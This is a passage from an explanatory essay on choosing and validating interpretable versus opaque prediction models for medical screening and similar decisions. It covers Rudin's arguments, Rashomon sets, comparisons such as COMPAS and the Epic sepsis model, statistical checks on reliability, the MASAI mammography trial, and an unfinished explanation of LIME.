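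The buyer should also try several types of interpretable model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas were usually best at predicting a quantity. No method was consistently ahead at sorting cases into two groups, as in screening, and the best one could not be predicted from a dataset's characteristics. The study compared interpretable methods only with each other, so it doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, a buyer would lose by choosing one over a black box.

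### Rudin's argument

Rudin has made the best-known case for interpretable models. It goes roughly like this:

1. When a decision can seriously harm someone, the people responsible need to be able to check how the model reached its output.
2. A post hoc explanation, from a method such as LIME or SHAP, cannot fully meet this need. If it matched the black box in every case, it could replace the black box.
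3. For tabular data, an interpretable model can usually be about as accurate as the best black box.
4. People who understand a model notice mistakes in it and in its data, and correcting them makes it more accurate.
5. So organisations should use interpretable models for such decisions unless nobody can build one that performs as well.

Tabular data fit in a spreadsheet whose columns each mean something by themselves, such as age or number of previous strokes. Step 3 is the most disputed. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accuracy generally requires more complex methods. Rudin replies that Breiman was thinking of straight-line models and CART trees, which are weak examples of simple models. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, had told Breiman much the same at the time. Hoadley's additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with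 2,000 connection weights, but Breiman thought this was an exception.

### The Rashomon set

Breiman also observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people describe the same killing differently. Rudin starts from this observation to explain why good simple models exist.

In 2022 Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, made the idea precise. Let F be all the models under consideration, L(f) the average loss (for example, the error rate) of model f on the data, and f* the model with the lowest loss. The **Rashomon set** contains every model whose loss is within a small margin θ of the best:

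Rashomon set = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

The **Rashomon ratio** is the share of F that belongs to the Rashomon set. Suppose F contains a million models, the best has an error rate of 10%, and 5,000 have error rates of 11% or less. With a margin of one percentage point, the Rashomon ratio is 0.5%. Suppose also that 1,000 of the million are simple enough to understand and are scattered at random throughout F. The chance that none of them is in the Rashomon set is about 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7%, so there is almost certainly a good simple model.

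Semenova and colleagues use random scattering only to give the intuition. The ratios in their experiments were far less favourable, with even a "large" one around 10⁻³⁷ per cent. Their more realistic argument is that complex models often have simple neighbours, meaning simple models that give nearly the same predictions. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a complex model and everything close to it, it must also contain the simple neighbour. This works only where such neighbours exist. A short tree can often imitate a long one on medical records, but a short tree that tests single pixels cannot be expected to imitate a network that classifies scans.

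**Noise**, or randomness in the outcomes, enlarges the Rashomon set. Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of cases and another about 14%, and then chance reverses 20% of the outcomes. The first model is now wrong in the cases it had right whose outcomes were reversed (0.9 × 0.2) and in the cases it had wrong whose outcomes stayed the same (0.1 × 0.8), which add up to 26%. The second model's error rate, calculated the same way, is 28.4%. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 2.4, so with a margin of 3 points the second model is now in the set.

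*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a further effect, which comes from how analysts choose models. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to another, so a complex model that fits the training cases closely tends to do worse than expected on new ones. Analysts notice this and restrict themselves to simpler models, a larger share of which are close to the best. The researchers observed this larger share in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. They expect a lot of noise in medicine and criminal justice, because whether someone falls ill or reoffends depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

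This is a good explanation of why simple models often do well, but it does not show that the screening service would lose nothing by using one. Noise can come from bad records as well as from chance, and Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy. If the service's records list some people who had the condition as healthy, a test against those records will understate how many more sick people the aid finds than the score does.

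The other difficulty is the margin θ, which Semenova and colleagues set at 5 percentage points of error. In the screening service, the aid makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases (50 missed people and 950 false alarms) and the score makes 1,020, a difference of only 0.2 points. But a program that cleared everybody would make just 500 errors, all of them missed people, and it would also belong to the Rashomon set. Screening therefore needs a loss other than the plain error rate.

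The theory does provide an easy test of whether a simple model is worth looking for. If several very different methods perform about equally well on the data, a good simple model probably exists. Across 38 datasets, Semenova and colleagues found that the methods performed similarly whenever the Rashomon ratio was large. But the methods also performed similarly on some datasets where the ratio was small, so the test can mislead.

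### What direct comparisons have found

The most famous comparison concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can use more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a rule list that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

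- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The two had similar rates of both kinds of error. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported a similar result in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). Their model used only age and number of previous convictions, and it was right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

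These results are a reason not to pay for COMPAS, but we can learn less from them about opaque AI than people often suppose. COMPAS is opaque only because it is secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it. The comparison shows that a secret formula need not be better than a public one, but it doesn't test whether a large modern model would beat both.

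A loan dataset from a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO provides a better test. Entrants had to build a black box and explain it, because the organisers assumed that no interpretable model would be accurate enough. Rudin and colleagues report that on these data, boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, were right 72.3% of the time and an eight-layer neural network 72.2%. An interpretable model made of small additive parts reached 73.8%. Each figure varied by about 2 points between test samples, so the models are best treated as tied.

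Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, made a much larger comparison. They used answers from 442,067 people in an American telephone survey to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. Their measure was AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen person with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. At first all ten of their models scored about 0.89. But two of the features partly gave the answer away, because a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan often follow a heart attack. Without them, the results were:

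| Model | Type | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Simple linear | 0.8405 |
| EBM | Additive | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 0.8439 |
| TabICL | Large pretrained network | 0.8440 |

If the models ranked 1,000 random pairs of people, the best opaque one would get about one more pair right than the EBM. Removing the two revealing features lowered every score by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. So a buyer who sees a high accuracy figure should ask which features the model used before asking what type of model it is. The study is strong evidence for Rudin's step 3, at least for data of this kind. However, the data were fairly crude, and the models were recognising past heart attacks, a task that is easier to set up than predicting future ones.

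Broader benchmarks are less favourable to interpretable models. *TabArena* is a public comparison of methods on 51 datasets, which its organisers chose from 1,053 candidates to represent real tabular data, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. *TabArena* (2025) gives the best EBM a rating of 1292 and the best black box 1569, which means the black box would win about 83% of their comparisons. Elo ratings don't measure the size of those wins, but the reported errors give a rough idea. The best method for each dataset had on average 14.4% less error than the EBM, and 6.4% less than the top-rated black box. If a 14% reduction carried over to missed cases, it would catch about 10 of the 70 people the transparent score misses. That gap is smaller than the one in the invented example, but not negligible.

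### Tabular foundation models

Since then the best black boxes have improved. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance, usually on huge numbers of artificial tables. The user gives it a table of past cases and a new case, and it predicts the outcome of the new case without further training. *TabTune* (2025) reports a typical accuracy gain of 2 to 4 percentage points over boosted trees. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The newest foundation models did best on average, with the largest gains where there were few cases or defaults were very rare.

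This last finding complicates the argument from noise, which is that a small, noisy dataset cannot support a complex model because the analyst cannot tell real patterns from accidental ones. A foundation model does not have to learn everything from that dataset, since it has already learned from other tables what patterns tend to look like. Noise still limits its advantage, because it cannot predict pure chance, but it may be able to make good use of complexity where a model trained from scratch could not.

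The gains are uneven. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that one such model, TabPFN-3, scored higher than the boosted-tree program XGBoost on small datasets about diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885). It scored lower on two large intensive-care databases (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792). *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on the next version by its maker, Prior Labs, says that earlier foundation models did worse than well-tuned conventional ones when the test cases came from a later period or from a group missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. The new version ranks first on all seven of the benchmarks the company highlights and has narrowed these gaps, but conventional neural networks still do best on the later-period, new-group and very large datasets. This weakness matters for a screening service,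 which always uses its aid on later patients than those in the training data.

Pretraining may also help interpretable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that produces the curves of an additive model in a single step. The network is opaque, but the user can read the curves.

Rudin is right that the accuracy gap between opaque and transparent models is often tiny for tabular data, and buyers should not accept a seller's word that it is large. But it is no longer safe to assume that the gap is zero, especially when there are few past cases, so the service has to measure it.

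### Images and language

Rudin has always treated images and text differently from tables. A pixel means nothing by itself, and Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have an advantage on such data. Rudin attributes this advantage to the lack of noise. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so a complex model can keep improving until it is nearly perfect.

For images, Rudin proposes networks whose reasoning people can partly follow. One such network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photo with parts of training photos, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they are based on. But they are less transparent than a points score, because the user can see which two heads the network matched but not why it scored them as similar.

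Medical images don't fit neatly into this division. Whether a scan shows a visible tumour is close to the chair question, but whether a woman will develop breast cancer in the next few years depends partly on chance. Rudin's team studied an opaque model that makes this kind of prediction from mammograms, and found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. They then built a much simpler model around those differences. According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on a talk by Rudin, the simpler model performed "nearly as well". That is a real achievement, but the remaining gap in performance may still mean some missed cancers.

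Rudin does not yet have a transparent alternative to language models. In the AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin says that nobody knows how to make them interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. In the same interview, Rudin accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, or where a person can check and correct the output, as when a program outlines organs on a scan.

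The screening service should therefore ask what data its aid uses. If the aid uses scans while the score uses only a blood test and three questions, some of the 4-point gap may come from the scan. It would be fairer to compare the aid with a score that includes measurements from the scan, such as the size of a shadow, even if a network takes them.

### How certain is the 4-point gap?

Suppose the service has built its best score, and the results are still 90% and 86%. Part of that difference may be luck. If the service tests the aid on one group of 500 people with the condition and the score on a different group of 500, the standard error of the difference is

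√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 500) ≈ 0.0205

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 4 ± 4 points, or about 0 to 8. So the aid might find anywhere from 0 to 40 more people a year than the score.

The service can do better without finding any more patients by testing both on the *same* 500 people. Suppose this happens:

| | Score finds | Score misses | Total |
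|---|---|---|---|
| Aid finds | 415 | 35 | 450 |
| Aid misses | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 430 | 70 | 500 |

In 450 of these cases the aid and the score do equally well. Only the other 50 say anything about which is better, and they favour the aid by 35 to 15. With b = 35, c = 15 and n = 500, the standard error is now

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(50 − 0.8) / 500 ≈ 0.014

The paired test narrows the interval to between 1.3 and 6.7 points, or 6 to 34 people a year. It is more precise because some cases are hard for any method. If each method is tested on a separate group, one group may contain more hard cases, which looks like a difference between the methods. Testing both methods on the same people removes this imbalance. Pairing would gain almost nothing if the two methods' mistakes were completely unrelated, but that is unlikely when they use some of the same information.

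The service still has to decide how much finding the extra people is worth. If the aid costs $200,000 a year more than the score, each extra person found costs $10,000 on the central estimate of 20, about $33,000 if the true number is 6, and about $6,000 if it is 34. If early treatment changes the outcome for one person in five, finding 20 more people helps four of them.

### What can outweigh a real gap

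Each extra item that staff enter is another chance for a typing mistake. Rudin points out that if staff enter 1% of items wrongly, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. For 130 items the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, compared with 4% for a four-item score. Many of those errors will hardly matter, but staff using a secret or very complex model cannot tell which ones do. With a points score, a nurse who sees three points for an abnormal marker can check the lab report. To cancel the opaque aid's advantage, uncaught errors would have to make it miss 20 of the 450 people it would otherwise find, or about one in 22. If the service tested the aid on real records with their usual mistakes, the 90% already includes this loss, and the comparison need only add what staff would gain by spotting errors in the points score.

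A related problem is that users of an opaque model may not know what information it leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If the formula were published, a judge could see the omission at once and would know to consider the seriousness of the crime separately.

**Ease of correction.** *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Rich Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes the classic example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model was a set of readable rules, one of which was that asthma *lowered* the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals regarded them as high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule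 and sent them home could have killed some of them.

The most accurate model was a neural network. It had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could inspect it to confirm this. The researchers decided not to use it on patients, partly because they did not know what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on pneumonia data. It also learned the asthma effect, but as a separate term that doctors could see and remove.

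A larger test on past cases would not have caught this mistake. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, so a model with the asthma rule scores better on those records than one without it. A small advantage in accuracy can therefore come from a pattern that would be dangerous to act on. The readable models also learned the rule, but their transparency helped because a doctor read the rule and knew that it made no medical sense.

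Rudin's experience suggests that corrections like this can improve predictions more than the choice of model does. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Engineers who could read the simple models then found errors in the data, and Rudin says fixing those errors improved the predictions significantly.

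People can correct some faults in opaque models too. At the threshold Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose, their EBM detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. They edited the model's terms for sex and adjusted its baseline for each group, which cut the average gap from about 13 points to 1. But they got almost the same result with opaque boosted trees by setting separate thresholds for men and women. Adjusting thresholds is enough when someone already knows which group the model does worse on, but it would not have exposed the asthma rule.

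**Cost.** A rule list is free to use, while COMPAS requires a licence. An opaque model can also take much longer to run. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' study, the EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the largest foundation model took about 19 minutes. That difference might matter for a whole country, but the screening service's 10,000 cases would take the slower model a little over two minutes a year. Building a good interpretable model can cost more than running an opaque one, because it takes skilled analysts, time with medical experts and often several attempts. A small clinic may not be able to afford that alone, but several clinics with similar patients could share the work and check the finished score on their own records.

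## Gathering evidence that the aid is reliable enough

The 90% for the opaque aid has to come from somewhere. If the company selling the aid supplied it, it probably describes old cases from the hospitals whose data the company used for training. The screening service needs to know how the aid will do on next year's cases in its own clinics. Several kinds of evidence can help to close that gap:

| Evidence | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
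|---|---|---|
| Maker's test set | The model's patterns also hold in cases outside its training data | Whether they hold in other places |
| Data from other organisations | The patterns hold in some other places | Whether they hold here |
| Silent running on local cases | The outputs are accurate for this service's patients and equipment | What staff will do with the outputs |
| Randomised trial | People do better when staff use the aid | Whether this is true in other settings, or after an update |
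| Monitoring in use | The aid still performs as it did at the start | Whether people would do better without it |

Each row down to the trial gives stronger evidence than the one above. Monitoring is weaker evidence of benefit than a trial, but it is the only evidence of how the aid is performing now.

None of this requires anyone to understand how the aid works, but testers then have to find the faults that someone might have noticed by reading a transparent model.

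### Test sets and silent running

Developers usually test the finished model on cases they set aside before training, and the result depends heavily on which cases these are. They often collect data on about as many sick people as healthy ones, because a random sample would contain few sick people. If an aid has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, about nine in ten of the people it flags in such a test set are sick, compared with three in ten at the screening service, where the condition is much rarer. A buyer should also ask whether the developer left out unclear cases, whether any patients appear in both the training and test data, and who decided the right answers.

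In silent running, the aid processes each new case as it would in normal use, but staff don't see the output. The service later compares the outputs with what it has since learned about the patients. This can catch mundane faults, such as a blood test that the local laboratory reports in different units. It also shows how well professionals judge the same cases without the aid, which allows the paired comparison described earlier.

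A short silent run gives only a rough estimate of the aid's sensitivity. In one month the service sees about 42 people with the condition, so a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of about 9 points either way. After a year the margin would be under 3 points. The service also shouldn't assume that people are healthy because both the aid and the professional cleared them. It can check by testing a random sample of them or waiting for later diagnoses.

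### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient from 0 to 100 for risk of sepsis, which doctors need to treat early. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays. They found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Outside tests of this version have found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

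Part of the trouble was that the model relied on signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. Hackstadt, in *Beyond Explainability*, blames this on the model being a black box, like a deep neural network, but the first version was a form of logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum. It was opaque because Epic kept it secret. If Epic had published the weights, a hospital doctor could have seen that an order for antibiotics counted towards the score.

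Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, so publication alone would no longer make it easy to follow, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. To compare them, the researchers set each system's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

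| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the original, which had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. But the thresholds differ so much between hospitals that one could not safely copy another's. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model's alerts were also right more often in Oregon than at MetroHealth, even though its AUROC was lower in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

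The 60% also excludes patients whose sepsis began in their first hour, because the model is unreliable in that period if there is no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases (0.6 × 0.7).

An outside test protects patients only if somebody at each hospital acts on the results. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

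### Shortcuts, changed case mix and small groups

A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answer in the training data for a reason that doesn't hold, or doesn't help, when the system is used. For example, an alert based on the doctor's own suspicion may often be correct, but the doctor learns nothing new from it.

A hospital can test for this shortcut without looking inside the model, by counting only the scores that came before the doctor acted. Wong and colleagues used the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis) as the sign that a doctor had recognised the problem. The second version's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Its correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctor's order, depending on the health system. The original version held up less well in this test.

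Models can also respond to a hospital's equipment. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and found that a network could also identify the hospital system an image came from almost perfectly. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from one hospital and about 1% of those from another, so recognising the hospital allowed a good guess at the diagnosis. A network trained on images from both had an AUROC of 0.93 on new images from the same hospitals, but only 0.82 on images from a third.

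The maker's test set would not have revealed this, because its images came from the same hospitals. Developers can look for such shortcuts by keeping all of one hospital's images out of the training data, or by scanning the same patients on two machines. They can also cover the suspicious area in an image. If the aid still flags the patient, it must be responding to something else in the image.

These last tests work only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Someone reading a transparent model can find one that nobody expected, such as the rule that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. With an opaque aid, the nearest substitute for reading the model is to test it in places that differ in many ways, with different machines, patients and working habits. A shortcut that depends on local conditions should then fail, even if nobody guessed what it was. These tests can still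 miss a shortcut based on a pattern that holds everywhere, as the asthma pattern may have done.

**Changed case mix** can lower performance even when the model has learned nothing wrong. Suppose the screening aid finds 95% of advanced cases and 70% of early ones. If 80% of cases are advanced, its overall sensitivity is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

Now suppose a publicity campaign brings people in sooner, and only 40% of cases are advanced. The aid's overall sensitivity falls to 80%, which matches the professional's on the old mix of cases. The professional's sensitivity might fall too, so the service would have to compare them again. The service could foresee this problem much more easily if the maker reported results by stage of disease.

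Averages can also hide **weak results in small groups**. Suppose 2% of the service's patients have had an operation that changes how their scans look, including ten of the 500 people with the condition. If the aid finds only five of those ten but 445 of the other 490, its sensitivity is 50% in the first group and 91% in the second, but still 90% overall. A doctor using a transparent score might notice that the operation affects one of its measurements. An opaque aid doesn't allow that check, so the service has to report the group's results separately, and it needs enough cases in the group to estimate sensitivity reliably.

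### How many clean cases are enough?

Defenders of computational reliabilism list validation and a record of successes among the indicators of reliability, but a buyer also needs to know how much of each is enough. For rare and serious failures, the buyer can work this out with a simple calculation.

Let *p* be the true chance of a serious failure in any one case. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We look for the largest *p* that would still give a clean run at least 5% of the time:

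(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the **rule of three**, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* cases without a serious failure. A hundred such cases are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the service needs about 3,000 cases if none fails seriously, or about 4,700 if one does.

Checking the aid on a small group takes many more cases. If a group makes up 2% of cases, the service has to process about 150,000 cases to see 3,000 from that group, which would take 15 years at 10,000 a year. Missed diagnoses are even harder to rule out, because only people who have the condition can be missed. Among the patients with the earlier operation, about ten a year have it. Even if the aid found all ten, its true miss rate in this group could be as high as 26%.

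Searching for these patients is usually better than waiting for them. Several hospitals could pool records of people who have had the operation until they had 3,000, without processing the other 147,000 cases. If that is impossible, the service can have a professional judge this group's cases without the aid.

The rule also holds only if the test cases meet three conditions. A case is clean only if someone has confirmed that the output was right, so thousands of cleared patients with no follow-up don't count. The cases also have to resemble future ones and be independent of each other. Independence is a particular problem for software, because a model repeats its mistakes. Three thousand scans from one machine provide almost no evidence about a failure that occurs only on another machine.

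### Simulated cases and a randomised trial

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announces the company's October 2026 study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors with different roles. For each of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system started with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests until it settled on a diagnosis. It was right in 83% of cases. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

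These differences are too large to explain away, and they show that the system can choose useful questions and combine the answers better than individual physicians working on the same simulation. The simulation did not test how the system would do in a clinic, where patients may forget a symptom or describe it badly. Journals also choose cases because they are instructive, and none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so the cases cannot show how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who has none. The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would refer many such patients to a specialist. Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital.

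Tests on real patient records are a step closer to practice than simulations. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study of 76 emergency patients in which an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis for 67%, compared with 55% for physicians, a difference of about nine patients. Like the simulation, this study measured diagnoses and not what happened to patients afterwards.

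The Swedish MASAI trial did measure what happened afterwards. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in a breast screening programme to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a commercial AI system first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes. These radiologists also used the system to help spot cancers.

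Earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers found at screening, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Some of the extra cancers may have been harmless, so the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, is more informative. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers decided in advance to call the AI arrangement "non-inferior" if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than in the control group.

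*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the 20% limit, so the AI arrangement narrowly met it. AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%" is too strong, because the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

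Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. This seemingly clearer success depends on how the researchers calculated sensitivity. They divided the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of about 76, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

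Some of the other 65 would probably have appeared at a later screening round, and earlier treatment may have helped those women. Others might never have caused trouble. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. Harmless cancers are therefore less likely to explain most of the difference, but longer follow-up would be better evidence.

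A randomised trial is especially valuable for an opaque system because random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance. If the AI system had relied on a shortcut that led radiologists to miss many dangerous cancers, the interval cancer rate should have risen, even if nobody had thought of the shortcut. A trial of this size can still miss a failure that affects only a few women. The trial also tests the whole arrangement, including any over-reliance by the radiologists, so it doesn't show what the AI system contributed by itself.

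A hospital therefore has much better grounds for adopting the MASAI arrangement than for letting MAI-DxO guide its diagnoses, even though MAI-DxO's lead over physicians is far larger. But almost five years passed between the first woman's enrolment and the publication of the interval-cancer results, and a maker may release several new versions in that time. A new version may well be better, but the trial did not test it, so a hospital should at least run it silently alongside the old one before switching.

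### Setting a stopping threshold before launch

Drift is a gradual change in a model's performance as patients, equipment or working habits change. The service should decide before launch what result would make it stop using the aid, because once staff are used to it and managers have defended the purchase, they may be tempted to explain a quarter of poor results as bad luck.

Chance does produce bad quarters, so the threshold has to allow for it. In a typical quarter the service sees 125 people with the condition. If the aid's sensitivity is still 90%, it will miss 12 or 13 of them on average. Suppose the service decides to stop if the aid misses 20 or more:

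| True sensitivity | Chance of stopping in a given quarter |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 2% |
| 85% | about 40% |
| 80% | about 90% |

With this threshold, the service would stop an aid whose performance had not declined about once in ten years, by chance. It would very probably notice a fall to the professional's level within one quarter's cases, but might take several quarters to notice a fall to 85%. A lower threshold would detect smaller declines sooner but cause more false stops. The right choice depends on how much harm a missed case does and how much the service loses by working without the aid for a while.

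Missed cases are discovered slowly. Testing a random tenth of the people the aid clears would find only about one missed case a quarter, so the service has to rely largely on later diagnoses, which may take a year or more to arrive. For a faster warning, the service also needs to track how many people the aid flags, normally about 350 of the 2,500 seen in a quarter. Chance alone would rarely take that number below 300 or above 400, so a number outside this range is a reason to investigate at once. The aid might have gone wrong, or there might only be more sick people coming in. Even a normal number does not prove that the aid is working, because it could be flagging the wrong people in the usual numbers.

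Using an aid can also distort the records used to check it. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could cause its own prediction to be counted as correct. The share of patients with recorded sepsis did not change after the new model arrived, which suggests that this was not a large problem. Conversely, if a warning leads to early treatment that prevents the illness, the warning looks like a false alarm.

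A stopping threshold is useful only if the service can stop using the aid. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of the sepsis model silently at the same time, but couldn't because the hospitals depended on them for patient care. The screening service should name the person who can switch the aid off, and keep a working alternative, such as the transparent score or enough professionals to screen without the aid.

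### Advice with no known right answer

All of these methods need a right answer to compare the output with, even if it isn't known until years later. Some advice can't be checked this way. For example, if the service asks a language model whether to spend a grant on evening appointments or on a mobile clinic, the service will fund only one and never learn how the other would have turned out.

Vardi and Sedoc propose testing how well such a recommendation survives changes to the question. Their tests have four levels, which they apply to choices between two options:

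- **Repetition.** Does the model give the same recommendation when someone asks the same question again?
- **Irrelevant changes.** Does the recommendation stay the same if the mobile clinic comes first in the question, or if the wording changes but the meaning doesn't?
- **Added detail.** Does it survive reasonable details, such as that most patients work during the day?
- **Wider contexts.** Does it also hold for related situations, such as a service in a neighbouring region?

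A recommendation that fails either of the first two tests has no support, because it depends on chance or wording. Failing the third is less serious and can be informative. If the model switches to evening appointments when told that most patients work during the day, the manager knows to check whether they do before deciding. A recommendation that passes the first three tests but fails the fourth is supported for this service but not more widely.

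Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 questions with seven language models. People tended to agree more with each other on the recommendations that survived more tests. This association was positive for all seven models and statistically significant for six. It remained after they controlled for how difficult the decisions were, and the tests captured information that the models' stated confidence did not.

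Agreement among people is only indirect evidence, since people can share a mistake. A model with a consistent bias against mobile clinics could pass all four tests, so the tests are better at identifying advice to ignore than advice to follow. For advice that passes, the manager can ask a few experienced people to answer the same question before they see the model's recommendation, and find out why any of them disagree.

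## Checking whether explanations of the aid can be believed

Tests can show the screening service how often its aid is right, but not why it flagged a particular person. Sellers often add a post hoc explanation, such as the display "marker +0.31, age +0.12". LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for producing such numbers. Language models can instead generate explanations in sentences.

### How LIME explains a refused loan

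Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works with any model because it needs only the model's outputs. Suppose a bank uses an opaque model to score loan applicants, and lends to those with 40 points or more. An applicant who earns $24,000 a year and owes $10,000 gets 26 points. To explain this score, LIME

1. makes up several thousand similar applicants by varying the income and debts,
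2. gets the opaque model's score for each of them,
3. gives more weight to those who most resemble the real applicant, and
4. finds a simple formula that comes close to these scores, with a penalty for complexity.

With income and debts in thousands of dollars, the formula might be

score ≈ 10 + 1.5 × income − 2 × debts

For this applicant the formula gives 10 + 36 − 20 = 26, which is correct. It also implies that paying off $7,000 would add the missing 14 points. But suppose that in the opaque model, repayments stop raising the score once the debt falls to $5,000. Then only the first $5,000 of repayments count, the score stops at 36, and the bank refuses the applicant again. The formula was accurate for people who owe about $10,000, but the applicant now owes $3,000.

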